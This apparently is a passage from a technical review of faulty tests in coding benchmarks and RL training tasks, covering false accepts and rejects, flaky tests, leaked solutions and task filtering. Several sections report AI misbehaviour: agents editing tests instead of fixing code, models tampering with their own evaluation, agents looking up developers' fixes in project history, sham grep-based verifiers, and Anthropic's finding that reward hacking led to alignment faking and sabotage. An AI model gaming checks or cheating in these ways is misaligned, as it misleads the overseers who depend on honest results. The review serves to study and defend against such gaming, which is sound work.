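OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of Verified, and there may be more among the 362 tasks it left out.

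Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as faulty only if both answers were no. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, although these were fairly clear cases. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

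The 30 best agents on Verified resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks may also be harder, so this gap doesn't prove that the tests were at fault. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the excessive requirements, and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. However, loosening tests lets more patches through even if the original tests were fair. When the model had to loosen the tests of unflagged tasks as well, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. The share of rejected patches that were actually correct is therefore probably well below 61%.

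SWE-bench Pro has similar problems despite considerable human checking. Deng and colleagues had reviewers remove tests that were irrelevant or too broad. They also added a list of requirements to each description and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call. Without these additions, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, but removing the additions also makes the tasks harder because the agent has less information about what to build.

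Even with the additions, OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged 27.4% of the public tasks broken, and its human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed some broken tasks. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

Tests can also accept wrong patches. To measure how often this happens, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write plausible but wrong patches, and then to write tests that catch them. This produced stronger tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

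In one task, the web framework Django has to give a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed although they would fail on a password stored as a number. Some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes, since language models wrote the new tests. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening any test that rejected a patch equivalent to the reference.

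Earlier estimates are lower. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which raises the scores of the tools it studied by 6.4 points on average. Running all of the developers' tests, including those the benchmark leaves out, exposed only half of the study's 22 confirmed wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports an older manual check of 251 patches from one agent, which found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. The studies used different agents and ways of finding errors, so the higher recent figure does not mean that the tests got worse.

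These studies count only the wrong patches that agents happened to submit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately searched for wrong patches that pass the tests. They found one for 28.5% of the Verified tasks they sampled.

Errors from tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak partly cancel out in a benchmark score. Counting every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the top agents' scores by up to 12 points, while Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower them by about 15 points on average. The errors don't cancel out in training, because a model learns from each wrongly judged attempt separately.

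### Flaky tests and leaked solutions

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the reference patch for each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks three times, with different random seeds and test orders. They dropped the 166 tasks (6.8%) whose results varied. Most of these depended on the order of items in a set, Python's random hash seed, or the time zone. In SWE-rebench, another collection of executable tasks, they dropped 9.4%.

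Three runs miss many tasks whose tests fail only occasionally. If a task's tests fail at random one time in ten, the chance of mixed results in three runs is 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³, or 27%. The real share of flaky tasks is therefore probably higher than the measured share.

Leaked solutions are also common. In a 2024 analysis cited in *SWE-Bench++* (2025), 32.67% of an agent's successes were on tasks where the issue or its comments contained the correct code or pointed directly to it. Solutions can also leak through the project's history, as Tao and colleagues found with their teacher model.

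A model may also remember the solution from its earlier training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. Tests that require unstated details favor models that have already seen the fix. Reinforcement learning on such a task would reward the model for remembering the fix.

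### Why hard tasks suffer most

Let p be the chance that an attempt is really right, a the chance that the tests accept a wrong attempt, and b the chance that they reject a right one. The accepted attempts then consist of right ones, which make up p(1 − b) of all attempts, and wrong ones, which make up (1 − p)a. So

share of accepted attempts that are right = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose p = 0.1, a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, and a model makes 1,000 attempts. The tests accept 90 of the 100 right attempts and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Only two thirds of the 135 accepted attempts are therefore right, although the tests misjudge just 5.5% of all attempts. The table keeps a and b the same and varies p.

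| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | Share of accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 15% |

On hard tasks, more of the passing attempts are wrong, because more of all attempts are wrong and each wrong one has a chance of passing the tests. A pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by (1 − b)/a, which is 18 in this example. Even odds become 18 to 1, but at p = 0.1 the odds start at 1 to 9 and reach only 2 to 1.

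By the same formula, false accepts lower the share of right attempts in the accepted set more than false rejects do. At p = 0.1, halving the false-accept rate a would raise that share from 67% to 80%, while halving the false-reject rate b would raise it only to 68%. False rejects mainly waste attempts, though they may also remove unusual solutions and leave the student with less variety.

The false accept rate depends on the agent as well as the tests. The commercial models that Pan and colleagues ran on SWE-Gym passed the tests on about 8% of their attempts. If a quarter of those passes were wrong, as in Zhang and colleagues' audit, the tests accepted only about 2% of wrong attempts.

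The figure is very different for the 30 strong agents on Verified. They made about 15,000 attempts, of which roughly 3,960 failed the original tests. Yu and colleagues rejected another 2,184 that had passed. If all of these rejected and failed attempts were wrong, the original tests accepted 36% of wrong attempts. This is probably because strong agents usually handle the ordinary cases that tests check and make subtler mistakes. The same tests may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve.

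Sampling a hard task many times does not solve the problem. If a model cannot solve a task at all, every accepted attempt is wrong, and with a = 0.05 there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 attempts will pass. This calculation assumes that all wrong attempts are equally likely to pass, but in practice the chance depends on the error. For the paging bug, the faulty rounding formula passes every time, while adding one to the page count never does.

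### Diluted examples and faulty rewards

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, false accepts cause the student to imitate some wrong solutions along with the right ones. The harm seems moderate, since Slinko and colleagues measured a small loss when they left failures in the training data. The dataset also stays fixed during fine-tuning, so the student's own mistakes can't add errors to it.

In reinforcement learning, faulty tests can reward a wrong solution and penalize a right one. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, and the tests accept one wrong attempt and reject the other seven, including the only right one. Under GRPO, the accepted attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the right one gets −0.38. The agent becomes more likely to repeat the wrong solution, which the tests will accept again.

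How much this matters depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If they are random, a right attempt earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns an average of a. The difference, J = 1 − a − b, is 0.85 in the earlier example. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training still works if J is positive, though more slowly, but more computation is useless or harmful if J is zero or negative. Random false accepts don't favor any particular kind of wrong attempt, so their effects tend to cancel out over many attempts.

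Some experiments support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, trainers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. False accepts also seem to do more harm than false rejects. In a programming experiment, the model scored 20.8 when the rewards had no errors. When J was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejects and 14.6 if most were false accepts.

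Errors in tests usually follow a pattern, because a missing test case lets the same wrong solution through every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers and adding deliberate faults to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up performing about as well as with a perfect checker.

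Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the models soon gave such answers nearly every time and stopped improving. Another version accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", a model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning and levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and invent the output, and its score fell to 0.6%.

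A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted these results. A checker that rarely made mistakes at the start could still cause a collapse, because the model learned to produce the rare answers that the checker wrongly accepted. Egashira and colleagues also found a case where a checker with a higher error rate did less damage than one with a lower rate.

These were simple tasks, and every question had the same artificial fault. In a collection of coding tasks, a gap in one task's tests may teach the model only a wrong answer to that task. The risk is greater if many tasks share a gap, for instance if their tests check only the case that the issue describes. In one programming study that Gupta and Joshi list, the main effect of ordinary weak tests was to make training look more successful than it was. The tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems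 by only 0.20.

### Learning to pass without solving

Sometimes a model learns a general way to satisfy the tests without doing the task. Anthropic uses the term specification gaming for behavior that meets the literal terms of a model's training but not their intent. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this reward hacking.

The clearest cases come from experiments in which the model could interfere with its own evaluation. In one that Gupta and Joshi summarize, two of eight models trained only by reinforcement learning discovered that they could do this, and cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts. The other six never learned to cheat, which shows that the outcome depends on chance. In another experiment, a small model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

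Agents trained on real software tasks do this too, though less often. Li and colleagues trained an agent with standard GRPO and classified its failures on SWE-bench Verified. In 6.7% of the failures, or about 4% of all tasks, the agent had changed the tests or their supporting files instead of repairing the program. A separate check caught these attempts and counted them as failures. With their own training method, which gives credit to individual steps, the share was almost the same, at 6.6%. Restoring the official tests before grading, as Amazon's service does, removes the benefit of such changes, but it can't help when the tests are too weak.

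Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves outside programming. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code, all in situations unrelated to passing tests.

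Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Three measures did help: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third, the model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other bad behavior. The researchers think a model otherwise comes to associate cheating with misconduct in general, and that the instruction breaks this link.

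The experiment shows that faulty coding tasks can cause wider misbehavior, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose environments they knew were vulnerable and told the model in advance about cheating. Still, in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior, and warned that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

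## Building and filtering tasks automatically

At SWE-Gym's rate of about five minutes of human work per task, 800,000 tasks would take one person more than 30 years of work. Several companies therefore have language models install the codebases and write the test scripts. The models work quickly but produce many bad tasks, so the value of the resulting dataset depends on how well later filters remove them.

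### From 33 million pull requests to 807,693 tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe a very large project of this kind at Alibaba. It had five steps:

1. The team collected about 33.3 million GitHub pull requests from 2021 to 2025.
2. They dropped those that changed too many files or lines, or that contained no tests, and gave priority to those linked to an issue. About 1 million remained.
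3. A language model split each pull request into a fix patch and a test patch.
4. A building agent applied the test patch, installed the dependencies and wrote a script that ends with exit code 0 for a pass and any other code for a failure. The script could run the developers' tests or new ones that the agent wrote.
5. A program ran the script on the code without the fix and then with it. The script had to fail the first time and pass the second. If it didn't, the agent received the result and tried again, up to a limit of, for example, 100 turns.

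The agent could also apply and remove the fix while it worked, to test its own script. Since only the exit code matters, the procedure works for any programming language, though not equally well. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, the agent succeeded with 85.4% of the Python projects but 57.5% of those in C and C++.

At full scale, the agent succeeded on 75.9% of the candidates, which gave 717,122 tasks. Chen and colleagues added 90,571 more from pull requests without an issue, using the pull request's title and description as the instruction. The resulting 807,693 tasks come from 52,960 repositories and represent about 2.4% of the original pull requests.

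### Scripts that search for the fix's text

The before-and-after check has a loophole. For the paging bug, a building agent could submit this one-line script:

```bash
grep -q "page_size - 1" paging.py
```

The `grep` command searches a file for a piece of text. Here the text occurs only in the developer's fix, so the script fails on the old code and passes on the new code without running the shop's program. The script would reject a correct fix that uses `math.ceil`, and accept any faulty patch that contained the text, even in a comment.

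To catch such sham verifiers, Chen and colleagues had a language model read every script and look for text searches that replace a real build or test command. A flagged script counts as a failed attempt, and the agent has to write another. Because this check runs while the agent is still working, the team can often keep a pull request that a later filter would have discarded.

Sham verifiers are common enough to matter. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that passed the before-and-after check for 85.0% of the 320 pull requests, but about one in 12 of those scripts was a sham. The rate was about one in 20 for Alibaba's own builder, which the team had trained on successful building attempts that weren't shams. At that rate, a collection of 800,000 tasks would contain about 40,000 worthless verifiers. These figures depend on the detector's accuracy, and the paper gives no error rate for it.

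### How far to trust the success rates

The retries in step five raised the build success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests, rescuing about two thirds of the failures. The rates on the 320-case benchmark (78.4%) and in full production (75.9%) were much lower. One possible reason is that the 94% includes shams, which the other two rates exclude. Another is that the held-out set was easier. Each retry also gives a bad script another chance to get past an imperfect check, just as an agent that can't solve a task may eventually pass weak tests by luck.

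A genuine test script can still test the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues found vague task descriptions, environments that didn't match the stated requirements, and tests that didn't fit the description. They built a second agent to judge each finished task, and it reached 78.7% accuracy on human-labelled tasks. The agent rated the collection about as good as SWE-rebench, an earlier collection, and the new one has 38 times as many tasks.

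A later paper from the same group, the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), splits the judgment into whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. One version of the judge recognized 86% of the clear instructions (recall), and every instruction it called clear was clear (100% precision). Precision and recall were both 78.7% on whether the tests match the instruction. Chen and colleagues' accuracy is the same figure, which suggests that it also refers to this harder question. The published percentages fit a benchmark with only 47 well-matched tasks, so the estimate could easily be off by several points.

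How useful such a judge is depends on how many tasks are sound to begin with. Suppose that half of the 807,693 tasks are sound and the judge is right 78.7% of the time on both sound and faulty tasks. It would keep about 404,000 tasks, of which 86,000 would be faulty, and discard 86,000 sound ones. If 80% of the tasks were sound, only about 6% of those kept would be faulty, but slightly more than half of those discarded would be sound. The judge is therefore most useful on poor collections, because on good ones it mainly reduces the number of tasks for a small gain in quality.

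### Training on SWE-Universe

Chen and colleagues first used the tasks for mid-training, a stage between a model's general training and its final fine-tuning. Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted the tasks in five scaffolds. The team kept 500,000 trajectories, totaling 30 billion tokens, that passed both the test scripts and a quality filter. Unlike in ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning, the student was trained to predict the command output as well as the agent's own text, so that it would also learn how programs behave.

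Over 2,000 training steps, the student's score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The larger gain on Multilingual fits the fact that only a quarter of the collection's tasks are in Python. In a separate reinforcement learning run, a 30-billion-parameter model's score on Multilingual rose from about 32% to 42.0%. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, scored 75.3% on Verified after training with the method, but the paper doesn't report its score before that training.

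These results show that a model can learn a lot from automatically built tasks. The team trained no model on unfiltered tasks, so the results don't show what the filters contributed. They also don't show that 800,000 tasks work better than 80,000.

### Other starting points for a task

Pull requests with tests are limited in number, and some builders do without them. SWE-smith starts from working code. A program plants a bug, and the existing tests that now fail become the fail-to-pass tests. For the shop's program, it could take the repaired `page_count` and change the division back. The reference patch restores the original code, and many tasks can share one installation. By July 2026, when Prime Intellect published *Scaling Agentic RL*, the collection had grown to 88,130 tasks in eight languages. But a planted bug can become a task only if the project's existing tests catch it, and planted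 bugs tend to be small, as SWE-Lego's were.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) builds tasks from commits, the individual changes in a project's history. Many commits have no tests, so the team generated the missing ones. Most commits also have no issue, so a language model wrote one by working backwards from the code change. Its descriptions were too generic at first, but became more precise when the model also received the failing tests and their output, which people often include in bug reports. This produced 8,135 tasks, about two and a half times as many as issues alone would have allowed. After the team removed repositories that also appear in SWE-bench, 4,578 tasks remained.

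The generated descriptions seem to work as well as real ones. A model trained on 400 trajectories from real issues resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on 400 from generated descriptions resolved 27.8%. Training on the full set of 3,321 successful trajectories brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 34.4%, compared with 20.6% for the same base model trained on SWE-Gym's 491. The number of trajectories explains at least as much of that difference as the tasks do.

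*CodeMidas* (September 2026) builds tasks from source code alone. An agent picks a feature that users can access directly, such as a command or a library function, removes its main code and describes what the feature should do. It then runs the original code on many inputs and turns the results into tests. A second review removes any test requirement that the description doesn't support. For example, if the description says only that a page size of zero must raise a certain type of error, the test may check the type but not the wording of the message.

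Filtering left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 languages. The median reference solution changes 142 lines. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised the score of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs, the model passed at least 95% of the tests on 21.5% of tasks, up from 4.5%. Late in training, the model made 40 reading and searching requests before its first edit, compared with 27 early on. It also ran a wider range of checks on its finished work, and attempts with such checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task.

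| Starting material | Description | Tests | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (SWE-Universe) | Issue, or the pull request's own text | Developers' or generated | 807,693 |
| Commits (R2E-Gym) | Generated | Developers' or generated | 8,135 |
| Working code with planted bugs (SWE-smith) | Generated | Existing tests that the bug breaks | 88,130 |
| Source code alone (*CodeMidas*) | Generated | Generated by running the original | 5,545 |

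The counts are not a fair ranking of the methods, because CodeMidas applied much stricter filters than the others before counting.

### Catching broken and unstable environments

The most basic fault is an environment that doesn't run properly. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a process in which one agent wrote the installation script and another checked it in a clean sandbox. Because an exit code can indicate success even when most of the tests never started, the checking agent read the detailed test results. It accepted the environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests were found and repeated runs gave the same outcome.

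At first, only 16.5% of builds succeeded. The rate rose to 57.2% after the team provided a prepared base system, templates for each language and a library of installation recipes that had worked before. The process produced more than 100,000 environments. Building 100,000 would take about 606,000 attempts at the old rate and 175,000 at the new one. The gain comes from better building rather than better filtering. The 57.2% rate isn't comparable with SWE-Universe's 75.9% because the projects and acceptance rules differ.

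To catch unstable tests, *CodeMidas* runs each task's tests in six fresh containers, two with the feature missing and four with the original code restored. If the original code fails by chance in one run out of ten, four runs will expose the problem in only about a third of such tasks. Exposing it in 90% of them would take 22 runs.

Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing and training services, ran similar checks on tasks that other groups had published. Each task had to fail on the unedited code and pass with the reference patch. The company repeated failed runs up to ten times to tell unstable tasks from broken ones.

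| Collection | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego (real tasks) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The two multilingual collections lost more than half of their tasks. SWE-rebench V2 dropped entire languages whose containers were broken.

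The "365,000+ Environments" in the headline of the company's announcement include everything it made available through one interface, not only validated tasks. About 137,600 are web search questions and 28,600 are terminal tasks, which leaves roughly 198,000 in software engineering. The cleaned collections in the table add up to 34,554 tasks, or about 17% of the software engineering total. The other collections went through their creators' own checks, and Prime Intellect says it is still validating the rest.

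### Catching unclear descriptions and leaked answers

A task can run correctly even when its instructions are impossible to understand. *The Verification Horizon* mentions instructions of only a few words, and others that refer to private chat discussions. The KwaiKAT Team replaced the original issue texts with descriptions written by a model. Each contained a problem statement based mainly on the reference patch, a list of requirements based on the tests, and the names and interfaces that a solution must match. A further check removed descriptions that were still ambiguous or contradictory. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) instead labels suspect tasks, such as those whose tests require names that the description doesn't mention, so that people training models can decide which to leave out. In a sample of 60 tasks, every model tested solved the unlabelled tasks much more often than the labelled ones.

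An environment can also have the opposite fault and reveal too much. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often an agent uses the answer when it can find it. Qwen3.8-27B made 60 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Pro with access to the project's later history and the internet. It cheated in 19 attempts, usually by finding the developers' fix in the history, and resolved 65% of the tasks. When both were blocked, it never cheated and resolved 50%.

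Removing a project's version history is now standard, but the answer can survive elsewhere. *CodeMidas* creates tasks by deleting features from projects, and the deleted code may remain in compiled files, caches or an installed copy of the same package. *CodeMidas* therefore has an agent try to recover the solution by any means available, and rejects the task if the agent succeeds.

Filtering can't prevent all cheating, because no one can fully anticipate what an agent will try. In *The Verification Horizon*, agents still searched the cleaned history in 21% of attempts, but these attempts succeeded slightly less often than average. Attempts that retrieved a solution from somewhere else succeeded 72% of the time, against an average of 60%. Monitoring the agent's behavior during training, together with the task judge, cut the rate of successes through cheating from 28.57% to 0.56% across three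 benchmarks, while honest successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

### Alternative solutions that test the tests

None of these checks can detect tests that are too strict. Prime Intellect points out that the reference patch passes its own tests however arbitrary they are. The only direct way to expose such tests is to write a different correct solution and see whether it fails.

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an agent, called the ambiguity judge, that does this. It looks for requirements in the tests that don't follow from either the description or the visible code. Where practical, it then writes an alternative implementation and runs the tests on it. If the paging bug's tests required a particular error message for a page size of zero, the judge could write a fix with a different message. That fix would fail the tests, which would be evidence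 against the task.

A second agent looks for tests that are too weak. It lists what the description requires before it sees the tests, so that they can't influence the list. It then checks whether violating each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to write wrong solutions that pass the tests, such as the faulty rounding formula for the paging bug.

The Reflection Team doesn't report how many tasks these agents rejected. An earlier filtering stage is probably very strict, because the team has a model answer three questions about each task, three times each, and rejects the task after a single negative answer. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrongly negative for a sound task, and the errors were independent, only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of sound tasks would survive. Repeated answers from one model tend to agree, so the real loss is likely smaller.

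Zhang and colleagues used the same method in their audit of SWE-Gym and did publish the yields. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged every check in the fail-to-pass tests. Where either model flagged a check as too strict, agents wrote a reasonable fix that differed from the reference patch on that point and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected such a fix. Two of the researchers then reviewed 45 of the flagged checks without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with the models on 33, so the real share may be nearer 40%. Even 40% would be high for a collection that many projects have used for training.

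Liu and colleagues looked for weak tests in three other collections. They started with 21,099 tasks, of which 17,861 passed the usual before-and-after check. An agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches and graded them with the tests. In 5,351 tasks, 30% of those that had passed the check, a wrong patch earned the full reward. Liu and colleagues removed these tasks, along with those that had over-strict tests or other faults. That left 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 with rewritten descriptions.

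### Why pass rates are a poor filter

A cheaper filter runs an agent several times on each task and drops the tasks it always or never solves. The remaining tasks have both successful and failed attempts, which GRPO needs, but the filter doesn't show why an agent fails. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had over-strict tests, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A trainer who assumes the never-solved tasks are hard and saves them for later will therefore save mostly broken tasks.

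Dropping tasks that the model never solves does little good either. The 57 faulty tasks of this kind produced only 0.9% of the mixed groups during training, so they wasted computing time but taught the model almost nothing. The 85 faulty tasks that it sometimes solved, which a pass-rate filter keeps, produced 19.5%. In one of these, the issue asks for a warning about an outdated way of passing data but doesn't give its text. All eight attempts in one group added the warning, but only the two that used the developers' exact sentence passed, so the update favored that sentence over equally good ones.

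*SWE-Master*'s difficulty filter helped in fine-tuning, where removing tasks that always pass changes what the student model imitates. In GRPO, those tasks already contribute no learning signal.

### What filtering buys

Few projects have trained the same model on filtered and unfiltered tasks. The table gives the comparisons with published scores, all from reinforcement learning.

| Experiment | Checked tasks | Comparison tasks | Benchmark | Checked | Comparison |
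|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 512 audited | 512 original | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| The same | 512 audited | 512 original | SWE-bench Pro | 56.2% | 53.5% |
| *CodeMidas* | 5,545 filtered | About 8,000 unfiltered | DeepSWE | 21.7% | 17.1% |
| The same | 3,000 filtered | About 8,000 unfiltered | DeepSWE | 19.1% | 17.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 4,889 with stronger tests | The same 4,889 with original tests | SWE-bench Verified | 59.1% | 55.5% at best |

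Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the most careful. The team trained three models on audited tasks and three on the originals, using sets of the same size and nearly the same difficulty. On either benchmark alone, the gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. Averaged over both, however, every model trained on audited tasks improved more than every model trained on the originals. On a set of 100 development tasks, models trained on the originals peaked after 30 steps and then declined, while the others kept their gains, so a shorter experiment might not have shown the difference. Models trained on a third set, from which the team had removed only the never-solved tasks, did no better on average than those trained on the originals.

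Liu and colleagues also compared their 7,500 accepted tasks with an equal number of rejected ones, and the accepted tasks gave better scores throughout. This comparison exaggerates the value of filtering, because 42% of the unfiltered pool was acceptable but the comparison set contained only rejected tasks. Their final results are less clear. The same 4-billion-parameter model reached 62.0% on Verified with 3,606 unfiltered R2E-Gym tasks and 65.0% with the 7,500 accepted ones. On SWE-bench Pro, its scores with the two sets were equal in one version, and its score with the accepted tasks was slightly lower in the other. Several training settings also differed between these runs.

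In *The Verification Horizon*, models trained on filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro and about the same on Verified. Overall, the evidence suggests that filtering adds perhaps two to five points, about as much as other improvements to the data, such as removing failed trajectories.

### Repairing tasks instead of discarding them

A filter that rejects half the tasks wastes the work of building them, and often only one sentence or test in a task is at fault. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair tasks by adding missing requirements to their descriptions. On one task, adding a sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. But only 184 of 588 repairs passed their checks, partly because a repair must not reveal the solution.

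Strengthening tests is apparently easier than completing descriptions. Liu and colleagues fixed 4,909 of the 5,351 weak test suites, and the last row of the table shows the benefit. With the stronger tests, the model mastered fewer of its training tasks (29.0% compared with 40.9% after 250 steps) but did better on the benchmark, so it hadn't really mastered some of the tasks it seemed to master under the old tests.

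Zhang and colleagues strengthened tests and found no measurable effect. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because Zhang and colleagues' new tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks and caught a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed, whereas Liu and colleagues picked tasks with known gaps and fixed nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues' result also comes from single runs.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) goes further and revises tasks to make them more instructive. The agent's job in these tasks is to rebuild an entire project from a description. A construction agent changes the project, description and tests over as many as 12 rounds to raise the score

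Q = A × C × S

A is 1 if the original project passes the tests and an empty one fails, and 0 otherwise. C measures how much the project's functions depend on each other, as the share of function pairs in which one can reach the other through calls. S measures size:

S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of outside packages) − 2

A project with 4,200 lines and five packages has S = 2.4. None of this requires an agent to attempt the task, so the revisions take little compute. The method produced 10,159 tasks. A model trained on the revised tasks scored 46.4% on a benchmark of whole-project building, compared with 41.3% without the revisions. Its average over five benchmarks was two points higher.

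### Quality against quantity

*CodeMidas* provides the most striking evidence for task quality. Training on 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results than training on 8,000 unfiltered ones on all three benchmarks tested, and on DeepSWE even 1,000 filtered tasks gave a slightly higher score than the 8,000 (17.6% versus 17.1%).

The same experiment gives weaker evidence that more filtered tasks are better still. DeepSWE scores were 17.6%, 19.1% and 21.7% for 1,000, 3,000 and 5,545 tasks, but the published curves cover only 70 training steps with a batch size of 32. If a batch means 32 tasks, each model practised on at most 2,240, so the model with 3,000 tasks never ran out of new ones. Its lower score than the model with 5,545 would then be due to chance. The comparison with the unfiltered set doesn't have this problem, because filtered and unfiltered tasks differ in kind.

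The same arithmetic applies to other projects. Zhang and colleagues' runs could fit 1,280 groups of attempts, and even 1,000 steps with 16 tasks each would use only 16,000 tasks. A trainer with SWE-Universe's 800,000 tasks can therefore discard half and lose almost nothing, while discarding half of SWE-Gym's 2,438 is a real loss. The audit reduced SWE-Gym to 1,087 tasks, and nobody has tested whether a model learns more from these than from the full collection.

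The student model's earlier training may also matter. In *CLI-Gym* (2026), a study of terminal tasks, a model with no earlier training as an agent did slightly better with 417 unfiltered trajectories than with the 291 that passed a quality filter. A model already trained on software tasks did clearly better with the filtered set. This supports Shen and colleagues' suggestion that an inexperienced model can learn from faulty examples, although *CLI-Gym* filtered trajectories rather than tasks.

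Thorough audits may come to require less work. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude read each task once, without running any code, its judgment matched their final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched on 95%. Those verdicts came partly from the same models, so the agreement overstates the models' accuracy. The team also hasn't tested whether training on tasks filtered this way produces a better agent.
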